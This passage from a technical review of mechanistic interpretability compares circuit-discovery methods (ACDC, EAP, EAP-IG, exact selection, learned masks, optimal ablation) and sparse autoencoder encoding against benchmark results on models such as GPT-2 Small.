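| Would patching at most u neurons produce a target output? | NP-complete | In Σ₂ᵖ and NP-hard |
| Do some u neurons overlap every faithful circuit? | In Σ₂ᵖ and NP-hard | In Σ₂ᵖ and NP-hard |
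| How many faithful circuits have at most u neurons? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |

NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Σ₂ᵖ is one level higher and includes problems that put one search inside another. The global circuit problem has this form because checking a circuit on all inputs is itself a search for an input on which it fails. #P is the counterpart of NP for counting problems.

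Finding a circuit that is only slightly larger than the smallest faithful one is also hard. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size. They also rule out methods that can get within any percentage of it the user chooses, using more but still polynomial computing time for closer results. Three kinds of probabilistic guarantee fail as well. The problem remains hard when it is restricted to shallow networks or small circuits by fixing the depth or circuit size in advance.

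ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it cannot find the smallest circuit in every network unless P = NP. Adolfi and colleagues think it is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this explains why its circuits can contain many unnecessary parts and why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

We can't tell from these worst-case results how large the gap is on any particular trained network. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. That evidence is indirect, because unfaithful circuits and results that differ between runs can also come from small samples, a poor objective or several equally good circuits.

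Since the local problems are NP-complete, researchers can try to solve them by translating them into satisfiability problems, which involve finding whether some combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Existing software often solves these well in practice, even though the worst case is poor. The global problem is one level higher in the complexity hierarchy and has no such efficient translation under standard assumptions. Computers can still solve small instances of hard problems, and Hadad and colleagues take advantage of this.

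### How blocking sets bound the smallest circuit

A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the full network fail the test. If the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. Otherwise, the circuit would fit inside the network left after removing a blocking set. That network fails, but under a monotonic test, any network that contains a faithful circuit passes. A set that includes at least one member of every group in a list is called a hitting set. Every faithful circuit is therefore a hitting set for the blocking sets, and the size of the smallest hitting set is a lower bound on the circuit's size.

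Suppose a network has four components, and a circuit passes if it contains a and at least one of b and c. Component d is idle. The method proceeds by size:

1. Remove each component alone. Only removing a causes failure, so {a} is a blocking set. The smallest hitting set is {a}, which shows that every faithful circuit has at least one component. But {a} itself fails the test, so the search continues.
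2. Remove each pair that does not include a. Only {b, c} causes failure. The smallest set that hits both {a} and {b, c} has two members, for example {a, b}.
3. Test {a, b}. It passes, so it is a smallest faithful circuit.

If the search stops early, its lower bound is still valid, because finding more blocking sets can raise the bound but never lower it. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers often do it quickly. Finding the blocking sets takes more computation.

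Hadad and colleagues tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits with just 34 neurons, using 50 images and a separate circuit for each. They considered blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gives at most 6,579 candidates. Checking each candidate takes one run of a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about a network for every input in a region. They limited each run to 30 seconds and used 14 workers in parallel. If every run reached the limit, one image would take almost four hours.

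No greedy circuit was smaller than the lower bound, as the theory predicts if its conditions hold. In some runs the greedy circuit was exactly the size of the bound, so it was provably as small as possible. In others, the hitting set itself passed the test, so it was a smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues plot the individual results but do not report an average gap or the number of exact matches, so the experiment shows that greedy search sometimes finds a smallest circuit but not how often. Where a greedy circuit exceeded the bound, the search may have missed a smaller circuit, or the bound may have been too low because some blocking sets have more than three members.

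The test was also lenient because the patch values came from images almost identical to the original, so the neurons outside the circuit kept nearly their normal values. Hadad and colleagues excluded one case in which even an empty circuit passed.

### Why certified circuits measure a different error

Hadad and colleagues measured estimation error by running the same greedy deletion search with two tests. The first compared the circuit with the network on three sample images. The second used a verifier to prove that the circuit and the network stayed within a tolerance of each other throughout a small region around each image. The researchers then checked what share of the circuits found with the first test stayed within that tolerance throughout the regions.

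| Network | Components | Size with sampled test | Share that held throughout the region | Time with sampled test | Size with certified test | Time with certified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
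| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the circuits from the certified test held throughout the region because the search never deleted anything without a proof. For the sampled test, the share of circuits that held depends heavily on the size of the region. For the digit classifier, that share fell from 46% to zero as the region grew tenfold, while the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network.

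Both versions used the same greedy search, so these percentages don't measure how far either version was from the smallest circuit. In this experiment, testing on a sample makes the circuit too small because the search can delete components that matter on other inputs, while search error makes it too large by leaving in components that could have been removed. A circuit can have both errors, and its size may then look about right.

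Certifying each circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on networks with 8 to 72 components. In a second experiment, certifying each circuit against a range of patch values took about 90 minutes on the CIFAR-10 network.

Verifiers still don't work well on transformers, so researchers have no comparable lower bound for language models and can only look for smaller circuits. Chen and colleagues used learned masks instead of greedy deletion and report a circuit of only three connections that performs the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2. The hand-built circuit for that task has 1,041 connections in the graph used for ACDC. Part of this difference comes from the tests. Chen and colleagues require only that the right name be more probable than the wrong one, and they patch with zeros, whereas ACDC compares the full set of output probabilities and takes its patch values from other sentences. Measuring how much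 of the difference comes from search would require running both searches under the same test.

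## Whether better search changes the circuits researchers report

A fair test of search changes only how researchers look for the circuit and keeps the network, the inputs, the patching and the measure of success fixed. A handful of studies come close, and many of them examine a two-stage method that scores every connection and then uses the scores to select a circuit. Each stage needs its own test, because even a perfect selection from misleading scores can produce a poor circuit.

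### How a connection gets its score

In a transformer, the input to a component v is the sum of the outputs of the components before it. Patching the connection from u to v replaces one term of that sum, u's output z on the ordinary input, with its output z′ on the contrasting one. The attribution score is the straight-line, or first-order, estimate of what this does to the loss L, which rises as the network does worse on the task:

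score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇L(s)

Here ∇L(s) is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input s. This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), takes as little compute as the version for whole components, because the same gradient at v's input is used for every connection into v.

The score depends on the slope at a single point, which may be zero even if the loss changes a lot nearby. Suppose the loss is ReLU(z − 2) and patching moves z from 1 to 5. The loss rises from 0 to 3, but the slope at z = 1 is 0, so the score is 0.

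EAP cannot use ACDC's measure, a common loss defined as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output and the full network's. When nothing is patched, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP would estimate that every connection has no effect.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, show that misranking one connection can leave a circuit empty. On sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet", which call for a plural verb, a faithful circuit in GPT-2 Small needs the connection from the input to the first MLP layer (a block that processes each word separately). EAP ranked this connection too low, so the selection step chose many attention heads that received no input from the rest of the circuit. The researchers' clean-up step deletes such heads, and it left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 connections.

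### What integrated gradients repairs

Hanna and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. They borrow the idea from integrated gradients, an older method for finding which parts of an input matter, and call the result EAP-IG:

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1 to m

Here x and x′ are the ordinary and contrasting inputs in the numerical form the network receives. The gradient is again taken at v's input. In the ReLU example with m = 5, the slopes at 4.2, 3.4, 2.6, 1.8 and 1 are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, so the score is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, much closer to the true effect of 3. With more steps, the score would approach 3, because the average slope times the distance equals the total change.

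In a real network, the score would stay approximate no matter how many steps one took, because blending the inputs changes every activation at once, while patching a connection changes only one term.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They also built circuits from true patching effects for comparison. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and much more faithful on subject–verb agreement (the keys and the cabinet) and on naming categories ("diamonds, and other" calls for "gems"). On the category task, EAP-IG with the divergence as its loss reached full faithfulness with 2,000 connections, while EAP reached about half. On the John-and-Mary task, or indirect object identification (IOI), neither approximation matched true patching when the loss was the preference for the right name. Circuits built from true effects soon exceeded 0.8 faithfulness,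 while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off near 0.6.

EAP-IG succeeded even though its total error was about as large as EAP's and its ranking of all the connections agreed less well with the true ranking. But its scores correlated better with the true effects than EAP's did, and its top 50 or so connections overlapped more with the true top 50. Most connections hardly matter to a circuit, so errors among them do little harm. A crude version that averages the gradients at just the two ends did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

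### How scores become a circuit

The simplest selection rule, top-n, keeps the n connections with the largest scores. This often leaves components that receive nothing from the input or send nothing to the output, which researchers then prune. The greedy rule starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring connection that leads into a component already in the circuit, along with the component at the other end. Hanna and colleagues found that greedy selection gave more faithful circuits than top-n. Mueller and colleagues mostly used top-n in their benchmark, MIB, where only one scoring method needed greedy selection to give good results.

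Greedy selection can miss a strong connection that lies behind a weak one. Suppose A connects to the output with a score of 5, and B connects to it with a score of 3. The input connects to A with a score of 1 and to B with a score of 10. If the circuit can include only two connections, greedy selection takes the one from A to the output and then the one from B to the output. Neither A nor B then receives any input, so pruning deletes both connections. The best connected pair runs from the input through B to the output and has a total score of 13.

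### How the benchmark measures a method

A method can produce circuits of any size, so MIB scores the whole series. Let f(C_k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the network's connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit–model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Mueller and colleagues approximate both CPR and CMD from circuits of ten sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the network's connections. A high CPR means the circuits do the task well. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the components that oppose the right answer may prefer that answer more strongly than the full network does. CMD measures how far the circuits' preference is from the network's, in either direction, so 0 is best.

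Both integrals weight each circuit size in proportion to the range it covers. This matters for judging search because the circuits people hope to understand have under 2% of the connections, and so account for only 2% of the range. If a method went from recovering nothing to matching the network perfectly at all those sizes, its CMD would fall by only about 0.02. By contrast, randomly chosen circuits get a CPR of about 0.25, which a method would also get if its circuits recovered nothing until they held half of the connections and then improved steadily to the full network.

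Exact scores sometimes do worse than approximate ones on this benchmark. For IOI on GPT-2 Small, patching every connection gave a CMD of 0.02, slightly better than EAP-IG's 0.03. But on the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, exact patching gave 0.49, far worse than EAP-IG's 0.02.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, and checked how often each method ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it. Exact patching did so 28% of the time, worse than chance, while a variant of EAP-IG did so 81% of the time. They suggest that exact patching did poorly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which adds estimation error, and because it still scores each connection as if the others stayed in place.

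### Exact selection against greedy selection

The integer linear programme that Nikankin and colleagues used in place of greedy selection works from EAP-IG's scores. It decides whether to keep each connection and each component, and maximises the total score of the connections it keeps, subject to these rules:

- The circuit has at most k connections.
- It includes the network's input and output.
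- It keeps a connection only if it also keeps the components at both ends.
- Every component it keeps, other than the input, receives at least one kept connection.
- Every component it keeps, other than the output, sends at least one kept connection.

In the small example above, these rules force the programme to select the route through B. The cleanest test of search compares this programme alone with greedy selection. Nikankin and colleagues ran that test on MIB's validation data. The tasks were IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy school science questions.

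| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, exact | CPR, greedy | CPR, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.0411 | 0.0370 | 2.9302 | 2.9153 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0254 | 0.0242 | 2.2553 | 2.1928 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.0564 | 0.0646 | 5.4410 | 5.3489 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1403 | 0.1348 | 1.2421 | 1.3844 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.1234 | 0.1253 | 1.8217 | 1.8240 |
| Science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.0417 | 0.0477 | 1.9217 | 1.9197 |

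Lower CMD and higher CPR are better. Exact selection improved five of the twelve results and worsened seven, including five of the six Gemma-2 results. Most of the changes were small, so removing the search error in the total score had almost no effect on faithfulness.

One reason may be that the total adds up effects as if they were independent. Another is noise. When Nikankin and colleagues scored the connections on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of the scores for GPT-2 Small on IOI and 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice changed sign between samples. These figures exclude connections whose average score was practically zero. An exact optimiser has no protection against such errors, and may be more likely than a greedy one to pick connections whose scores are too high by chance.

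Nikankin and colleagues therefore tried two changes to the scores and the selection rule. Bootstrapping rescores the connections on resampled data and discards those whose scores have an uncertain sign. With ordinary greedy selection, it raised CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four. Combining bootstrapping with exact selection raised CPR further in three cases and lowered it in the other three. The other change reserves a share of the circuit for connections with positive scores, because ranking by size alone can let in too many that work against the right answer. With greedy selection, this cut GPT-2 Small's CMD on IOI from 0.0411 to 0.0221. With exact selection, CMD was 0.0370 with or without the reserved share.

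Their final entries combined exact selection with the reserved share for CMD, and with bootstrapping for CPR. They chose these combinations on the validation data and tested them on separate data:

| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, combined | CPR, greedy | CPR, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.4901 | 2.5061 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.2658 | 2.5092 |
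| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.6155 | 5.4516 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.0612 | 1.0926 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.8769 | 1.9145 |
| Science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.9104 | 1.8918 |

The combined methods won eight of the twelve comparisons, but the earlier results suggest that exact selection contributed little to those wins. Nikankin and colleagues write that the CMD version helped particularly with smaller circuits, where the benchmark's weighting would hide much of the gain.

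*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with later results on test data that entrants could not see. On IOI, a method that combined exact selection, bootstrapping and the reserved share had a CPR of 1.89 for GPT-2 Small and 1.71 for Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had measured 1.89 and 1.73 for plain EAP-IG on the same hidden data. (The baselines that Arad and colleagues print are lower because they match the public test data.) On multiple choice with Llama-3.1, the combined method's CMD was 0.45, much worse than plain EAP-IG's 0.14.

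These results are evidence that better selection doesn't improve circuits built from EAP-IG scores. A search that tests whole circuits, and so accounts for how connections interact, might still do better.

### Searching over all the connections at once

Learned masks are one such search. Each connection gets a number α between 0 and 1. At 1 the connection keeps its normal value, at 0 it takes the patched value, and in between it takes a mix of the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the α values together to keep the output close to the full network's while setting as many of them as possible to 0. In the plain version, some α values can settle between 0 and 1, which leaves it unclear whether those connections belong in the circuit.

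*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) avoid this by drawing the dials at random during training and learning the distribution they come from. Edge Pruning uses the HardConcrete distribution, which often gives exactly 0 or 1. Li and Janson propose an alternative, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which keeps an estimated probability θ that each connection belongs in the circuit. On each step, UGS sets most dials to 0 or 1 according to these probabilities. With probability θ(1 − θ), which is highest for the most uncertain connections, it instead draws the dial uniformly between 0 and 1 and measures the slope of the loss there.

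The uniform draw has a simple justification. If L(α) is the loss with one dial at α and the others fixed, then

∫₀¹ L′(α) dα = L(1) − L(0)

so the average slope is the full effect of keeping the connection rather than patching it. EAP measures the slope only with every connection in place. UGS measures it inside many different partial circuits, so a connection that matters only when its backup is missing can still earn its place. The estimate is slightly biased, because UGS moves several dials partway at the same time.

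Li and Janson ran UGS and ACDC on IOI, in both cases patching in values from sentences with different names. UGS found a circuit of 385 connections with a divergence of 0.220 from the full network. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about 800 connections, and the best ACDC circuit of a similar size had a divergence of about 0.42. Both searches take an hour or two on one GPU.

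This is direct evidence of search error in a trained network. At that level of loss, ACDC's optimality gap was at least 400 connections. The exact gap is unknown because UGS may not have found the best circuit. UGS also gave a better trade-off between size and loss than every other method Li and Janson tested. This held under four kinds of patching, on both IOI and the greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years. One of the other methods was HardConcrete masks. Li and Janson compared their own version with Edge Pruning, using Bhaskar and colleagues' code, and Edge Pruning did no better.

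On MIB, UGS was about level with EAP-IG by CMD on IOI, but clearly worse on multiple choice with Qwen-2.5, at 0.20 against 0.08. This is compatible with Li and Janson's result, because a search can do very well on its own objective and only moderately well on another. Li and Janson trained and judged circuits by the same divergence, mostly at small sizes. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask at one setting of the size penalty, used its probabilities to rank connections for circuits of every size, and judged those circuits by the preference for the right answer.

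Masks can also start from scores that take less compute to produce. One team in the shared task started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores, then averaged its results with three sets of attribution scores. Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 2.43 for this mixture on IOI with GPT-2 Small and 1.88 with Qwen-2.5, both well above plain EAP-IG on the hidden data. But memory limits how far masks can scale, and Mueller and colleagues could not fit UGS for the larger models in their benchmark on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

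### When a better result comes from different patching

Li and Janson changed the patching as well as the search, so the gains from each are easy to confuse. They argue that an ordinary patch can hurt a model's performance in two ways. It removes the component's information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component, it should split its probability evenly between the two answers. If a researcher patches in the value from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong answer, and the measured loss is far higher.

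Their optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(network with the component fixed at a, full network)

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that minimizes the average loss. A constant carries no information about the particular input. Any other replacement chosen without looking at the input, such as zero, the average, or a value from a random sentence, does at least as much damage on average. For the median component of GPT-2 Small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss with zeros and 33% of the loss with averages.

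For circuits, Li and Janson learn one constant for each component by gradient descent. The table separates the two kinds of gain on IOI.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search: ACDC to UGS | Patching from sentences with other names | 52% fewer connections at similar loss, or 48% lower loss at similar size |
| Patching: other names to optimal constants | UGS, 1,000 connections | 32% lower loss |
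| Patching: averages to optimal constants | UGS, 1,000 connections | 62% lower loss |
| Patching: random sentences to optimal constants | UGS, 1,000 connections | 88% lower loss |

Only the first row measures search error. In the other rows, the objective has changed, so a lower loss does not show that the earlier search missed anything.

How good the published circuits look also depends on the kind of patching used. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits that Li and Janson found at the same size as the hand-built ones had 29% lower loss on IOI and 42% lower loss on greater-than. Under the other kinds of patching, circuits smaller than the hand-built ones had 84–85% lower loss on IOI and 70–84% lower loss on greater-than. Depending on the patching, a researcher could conclude that the same hand-built circuit was fairly close to the best one or far from it.

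Li and Janson take the first reading, and count it in favour of optimal ablation because the hand-built circuits rest on a careful study of the mechanism. That argument assumes the hand-built circuits are roughly right, which is part of what a retest should check. Li and Janson also tested whether learned constants could make almost any circuit look good, using random circuits of 400 to 500 connections on IOI. Even with learned constants, the random circuits had a loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for an optimised circuit, so the constants alone cannot explain the optimised circuit's low loss.

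### How large the differences are at equal faithfulness

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) offers the widest comparison of circuit sizes. Khadka's own method uses reinforcement learning to train a program that removes connections from a circuit. The program is rewarded for making the circuit smaller and heavily penalized if faithfulness falls below a target. It starts from the 3,000 connections of GPT-2 Small with the highest EAP-IG scores, and can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 at a time, or all those that leave one component. Khadka trained it on twelve variants of three tasks, then applied it to seven new ones with a short round of extra training.

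The comparison uses the same graph and a faithfulness target of 0.9 for ACDC, greedy selection from EAP-IG scores, and the learned program. For all three, faithfulness is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's divergence from the full network to the divergence when every connection is cut.

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
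| Python documentation | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (reached 0.89) |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Missed target at 3,000 | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Capital cities | 113 (reached 0.72) | 3,000 | 650 (reached 0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |

The EAP-IG column gives the smaller result from two ways of computing the scores. On greater-than, pronouns and acronyms, EAP-IG's circuits were not much larger than ACDC's. On IOI the EAP-IG circuit was almost five times as large, and on the opposite syllogism almost thirteen times. These ratios are lower bounds on the search error in circuit size, because results from UGS show that ACDC's circuits can themselves be twice as large as necessary. Khadka tried only three ACDC thresholds and used only twenty pairs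 of inputs per task, so estimation error may account for part of the differences.

Finding ACDC's smaller circuits took between about 3,400 and 20,000 runs of the network per task. The learned program took about 2,500, but it first needed about 600,000 runs of training, plus about 40,000 more for each new task. Selecting from EAP-IG scores required no further runs. The learned program was meant to show that skill at finding circuits can transfer from one task to another, and Khadka does not present it as the better search.

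Better optimisation hardly helped in the integer-programming result because exact selection improved the total of fixed scores, each computed for one connection at a time. ACDC, UGS and the learned program instead run the network on candidate circuits, so their improvements count directly towards faithfulness. On this evidence, search matters a good deal when it optimises the quantity researchers care about.

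### Whether the explanation changes too

A smaller circuit could leave an explanation unchanged, for example if it only drops redundant connections between the same heads. It could also remove a head that the explanation relies on, or add one that nobody had described. Li and Janson report sizes and losses but do not list components, and Nikankin and colleagues do not say which connections exact selection swapped, so neither study shows whether the explanation changes.

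Khadka shows that a different search can change many of a circuit's connections while keeping nearly all the familiar components. For six of the new tasks, earlier researchers had named the attention heads or MLP layers responsible. The learned program's circuits, before any extra training, included 42 of these 44 components. Between 30% and 50% of the connections in the program's circuits would have been missing from a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score alone, and deleting those connections reduced faithfulness on nine of ten tasks.

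This is weaker support for the published explanations than it appears. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections, and GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so a circuit that size could include most of the named components simply because it is large. The comparison also doesn't cover components that the circuits contain but the published accounts omit.

Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-built IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. For greater-than, the corresponding circuit had a faithfulness of only 51%. Two circuits can share almost all their components and still behave very differently, because a single missing connection may cut off everything else.

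They therefore recommend running one task's circuit on another task before concluding that the two tasks share a mechanism. The circuit for naming categories recovered 61% of the network's performance at matching capitals to countries, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories. Component overlap is the same in both directions, so it could not have revealed this difference. The same kind of check would help when comparing old and new circuits for a single task.

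Stricter tests have found faults in published circuits, but they also leave open whether better search would change the circuits researchers report. Shi and colleagues could remove a fifth of the connections from two published circuits, but a trimmed circuit may still work in the way its discoverers described. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness depends on details of the patching, so researchers need to run the same test on an old circuit and a new one before comparing them.

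Very few retests exist. Li and Janson covered two tasks and Khadka ten, all on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Nikankin and colleagues covered six combinations of task and model, and their largest model had two billion parameters. None of these researchers repeated the search for a published circuit and then worked out what each component of the new circuit does. Khadka says that the method automates the search and leaves the interpretation to people. There is good evidence that better search can shrink a circuit by half or more, but hardly any on whether the published explanation of the mechanism would still hold.

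## Whether sparse autoencoders miss better codes and better dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) combines two searches. Training searches for a dictionary of directions, and the encoder then searches for each activation's sparse code, the few non-zero coefficients on those directions. Either search can miss a better result. A researcher can recompute a poor code without changing the dictionary, but a poor dictionary makes every code that uses it worse.

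### One pass instead of an optimisation

When the dictionary D is fixed, the best code for an activation x is the z that minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, weighted by λ. This sparse coding objective has no poor local optima, so iterative methods such as FISTA reach its minimum, typically after 100 to 300 steps per activation. Other versions cap the number of non-zero coefficients instead. The capped problem is NP-hard, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that several codes may fit the same activation equally well.

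An SAE skips the iterations. Its encoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

in one pass, using weights W and b that training has adjusted to work well on average. The amortisation gap is the difference between this code and the best code an optimiser could find for the same activation.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the gap cannot be zero. They consider activations of M numbers that represent N features, where M is smaller than N and at most K features are active at once, with K at least 2. They assume that M is large enough, roughly K log(N/K), for an ideal method to recover every code, and show that a one-pass encoder must still get some codes wrong.

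Overlapping features need different corrections in different combinations, and a linear encoder followed by a ReLU can't make them all. Suppose features i and j are active with strengths a and b. To recover the code exactly, the encoder's output for feature i must equal a, whatever b is. Before the ReLU, that output is a weighted sum of a and b, so the weight on a must be 1 and the weight on b must be 0. The same holds for every pair, so the matrix of weights from the N features to the N outputs must be the identity matrix, which has rank N. But the encoder computes its outputs from an activation of only M numbers, so the matrix has rank at most M, which is less than N.

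The argument also applies to two newer encoders. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. Both either set a value to zero or leave it unchanged, so neither can correct a strength that overlap has distorted.

The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible code with at most K active features, so it does not show that the gap is large on the codes a model usually produces. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier work proved that an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary can recover most randomly drawn codes. The theorem also does not apply to encoders with several rounds of refinement.

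*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares ideal nonlinear recovery with a purely linear readout. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, the nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and the linear one about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000. SAE encoders add a nonlinearity such as a ReLU, so these figures do not measure how far they fall short of ideal recovery, but they show how much information a simple readout can leave unused.

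### Optimising each code separately

Inference-time optimisation keeps a trained SAE's dictionary, discards its encoder, and searches for a new code for each activation. Lewis Smith tested it in the 2024 progress update from Conmy and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, using a relative of a greedy method called matching pursuit. Matching pursuit works as follows:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to explain.
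2. Find the dictionary direction that overlaps most with the residual.
3. Use the size of the overlap as that direction's coefficient, and subtract its contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat until the code has the desired number of directions.

Suppose x is 2 parts of direction d1 and 1 part of direction d2, and the two directions have an overlap of 0.5. The overlap of x with d1 is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and with d2 it is 1 + 1 = 2. An encoder that outputs these overlaps gives the code (2.5, 2), which counts the shared part twice. Matching pursuit picks d1 first, with a coefficient of 2.5. The remainder has an overlap of 0.75 with d2, so the final code is (2.5, 0.75). This is closer to the true code of (2, 1), but the first coefficient is too large because matching pursuit never revises it.

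Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen coefficients after each step, and here it recovers (2, 1) exactly. Smith used gradient pursuit, which approximates the refit with a single gradient step and runs faster on graphics processors.

Refitting cannot correct a bad choice of direction. Suppose x is the sum of two perpendicular directions, each of length 1, and a third direction of length 1 overlaps with each of them by 0.6 but points partly elsewhere. The third direction overlaps with x by 1.2, and the first two each overlap with x by 1, so a greedy method picks the third direction first. If the code can have only two directions, the method misses the pair that reconstructs x perfectly.

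Gradient pursuit usually preserved the language model's predictions much better than the original encoder with the same number of active features. Both used the same dictionary, so this is good evidence of search error in the codes. Smith also found that dictionaries from SAEs with about 100 active features per activation were better than those from sparser SAEs, even when the final code had far fewer active features. Researchers may therefore get better results by training with many active features and reducing the number afterwards.

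Better reconstruction does not necessarily mean a better explanation. Smith looked at a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability between the two methods. For one feature plotted in detail, the methods agreed closely when the feature was strongly present, but their weak activations were barely correlated. One reader suggested that the gain might come from "fiddly uninterpretable things at low activation levels". Smith did not recommend replacing the encoder without a more detailed study.

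### What happens when the true features are known

O'Neill and colleagues tested the encoders on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 measurements and 3 features active at a time. They matched each learned feature to a true feature, then scored each method by how well its coefficients correlated with the true ones, with 1 as a perfect score.

In the first experiment, the encoders learned from the true codes. An encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder, and the difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, and 200 measurements. In the second experiment, the methods received only the true dictionary. Optimising each code gave the best result, and the hidden-layer encoder again beat the standard one.

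When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, optimising codes on the SAE's dictionary no longer helped much. Full sparse coding, which optimises the codes throughout training, scored over 10% higher on the codes than the other methods and about 10% higher on the dictionary than the SAE. Better codes seem to matter most when the dictionary is already right, or when optimising them during training leads to a better dictionary.

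O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 directions. For 500 features from each method, one copy of GPT-4o wrote a description and another used it to predict where the feature would fire. F1 measures the accuracy of these predictions, where 1 is the best score.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Active features | Features that never fire | Median F1 |
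|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| SAE with a hidden layer in the encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | About 0.6 |

The hidden-layer result counts against the worry that a more powerful encoder will produce uninterpretable features. But it does not isolate the effect of the amortisation gap, because each method learned its own dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues say the reason for the higher score still needs investigation.

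The low score for iterative sparse coding does not show that better codes are useless. O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned the method for this scale, and they think poor training probably caused the low score. The method also used about half as many active features as the SAE, so their reconstruction errors are not directly comparable.

### Whether newer encoders close the gap

O'Neill and colleagues left TopK and JumpReLU SAEs to future work. Barin-Pacela and colleagues have since tested both, along with the standard ReLU version, on synthetic activations with a known dictionary. The test data included combinations of features that were absent from the training data. The researchers then replaced each SAE's encoder with FISTA and kept its dictionary.

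Replacing the SAEs' encoders with FISTA made little difference. In the main comparison, codes from both scored about 0.15–0.4 on the same kind of correlation measure. A classical method that alternates between optimising codes and updating the dictionary scored about 0.75–0.95. With the true dictionary, FISTA scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations, even with 10,000 features. The problem was therefore solvable, and most of the failure came from the SAEs' dictionaries.

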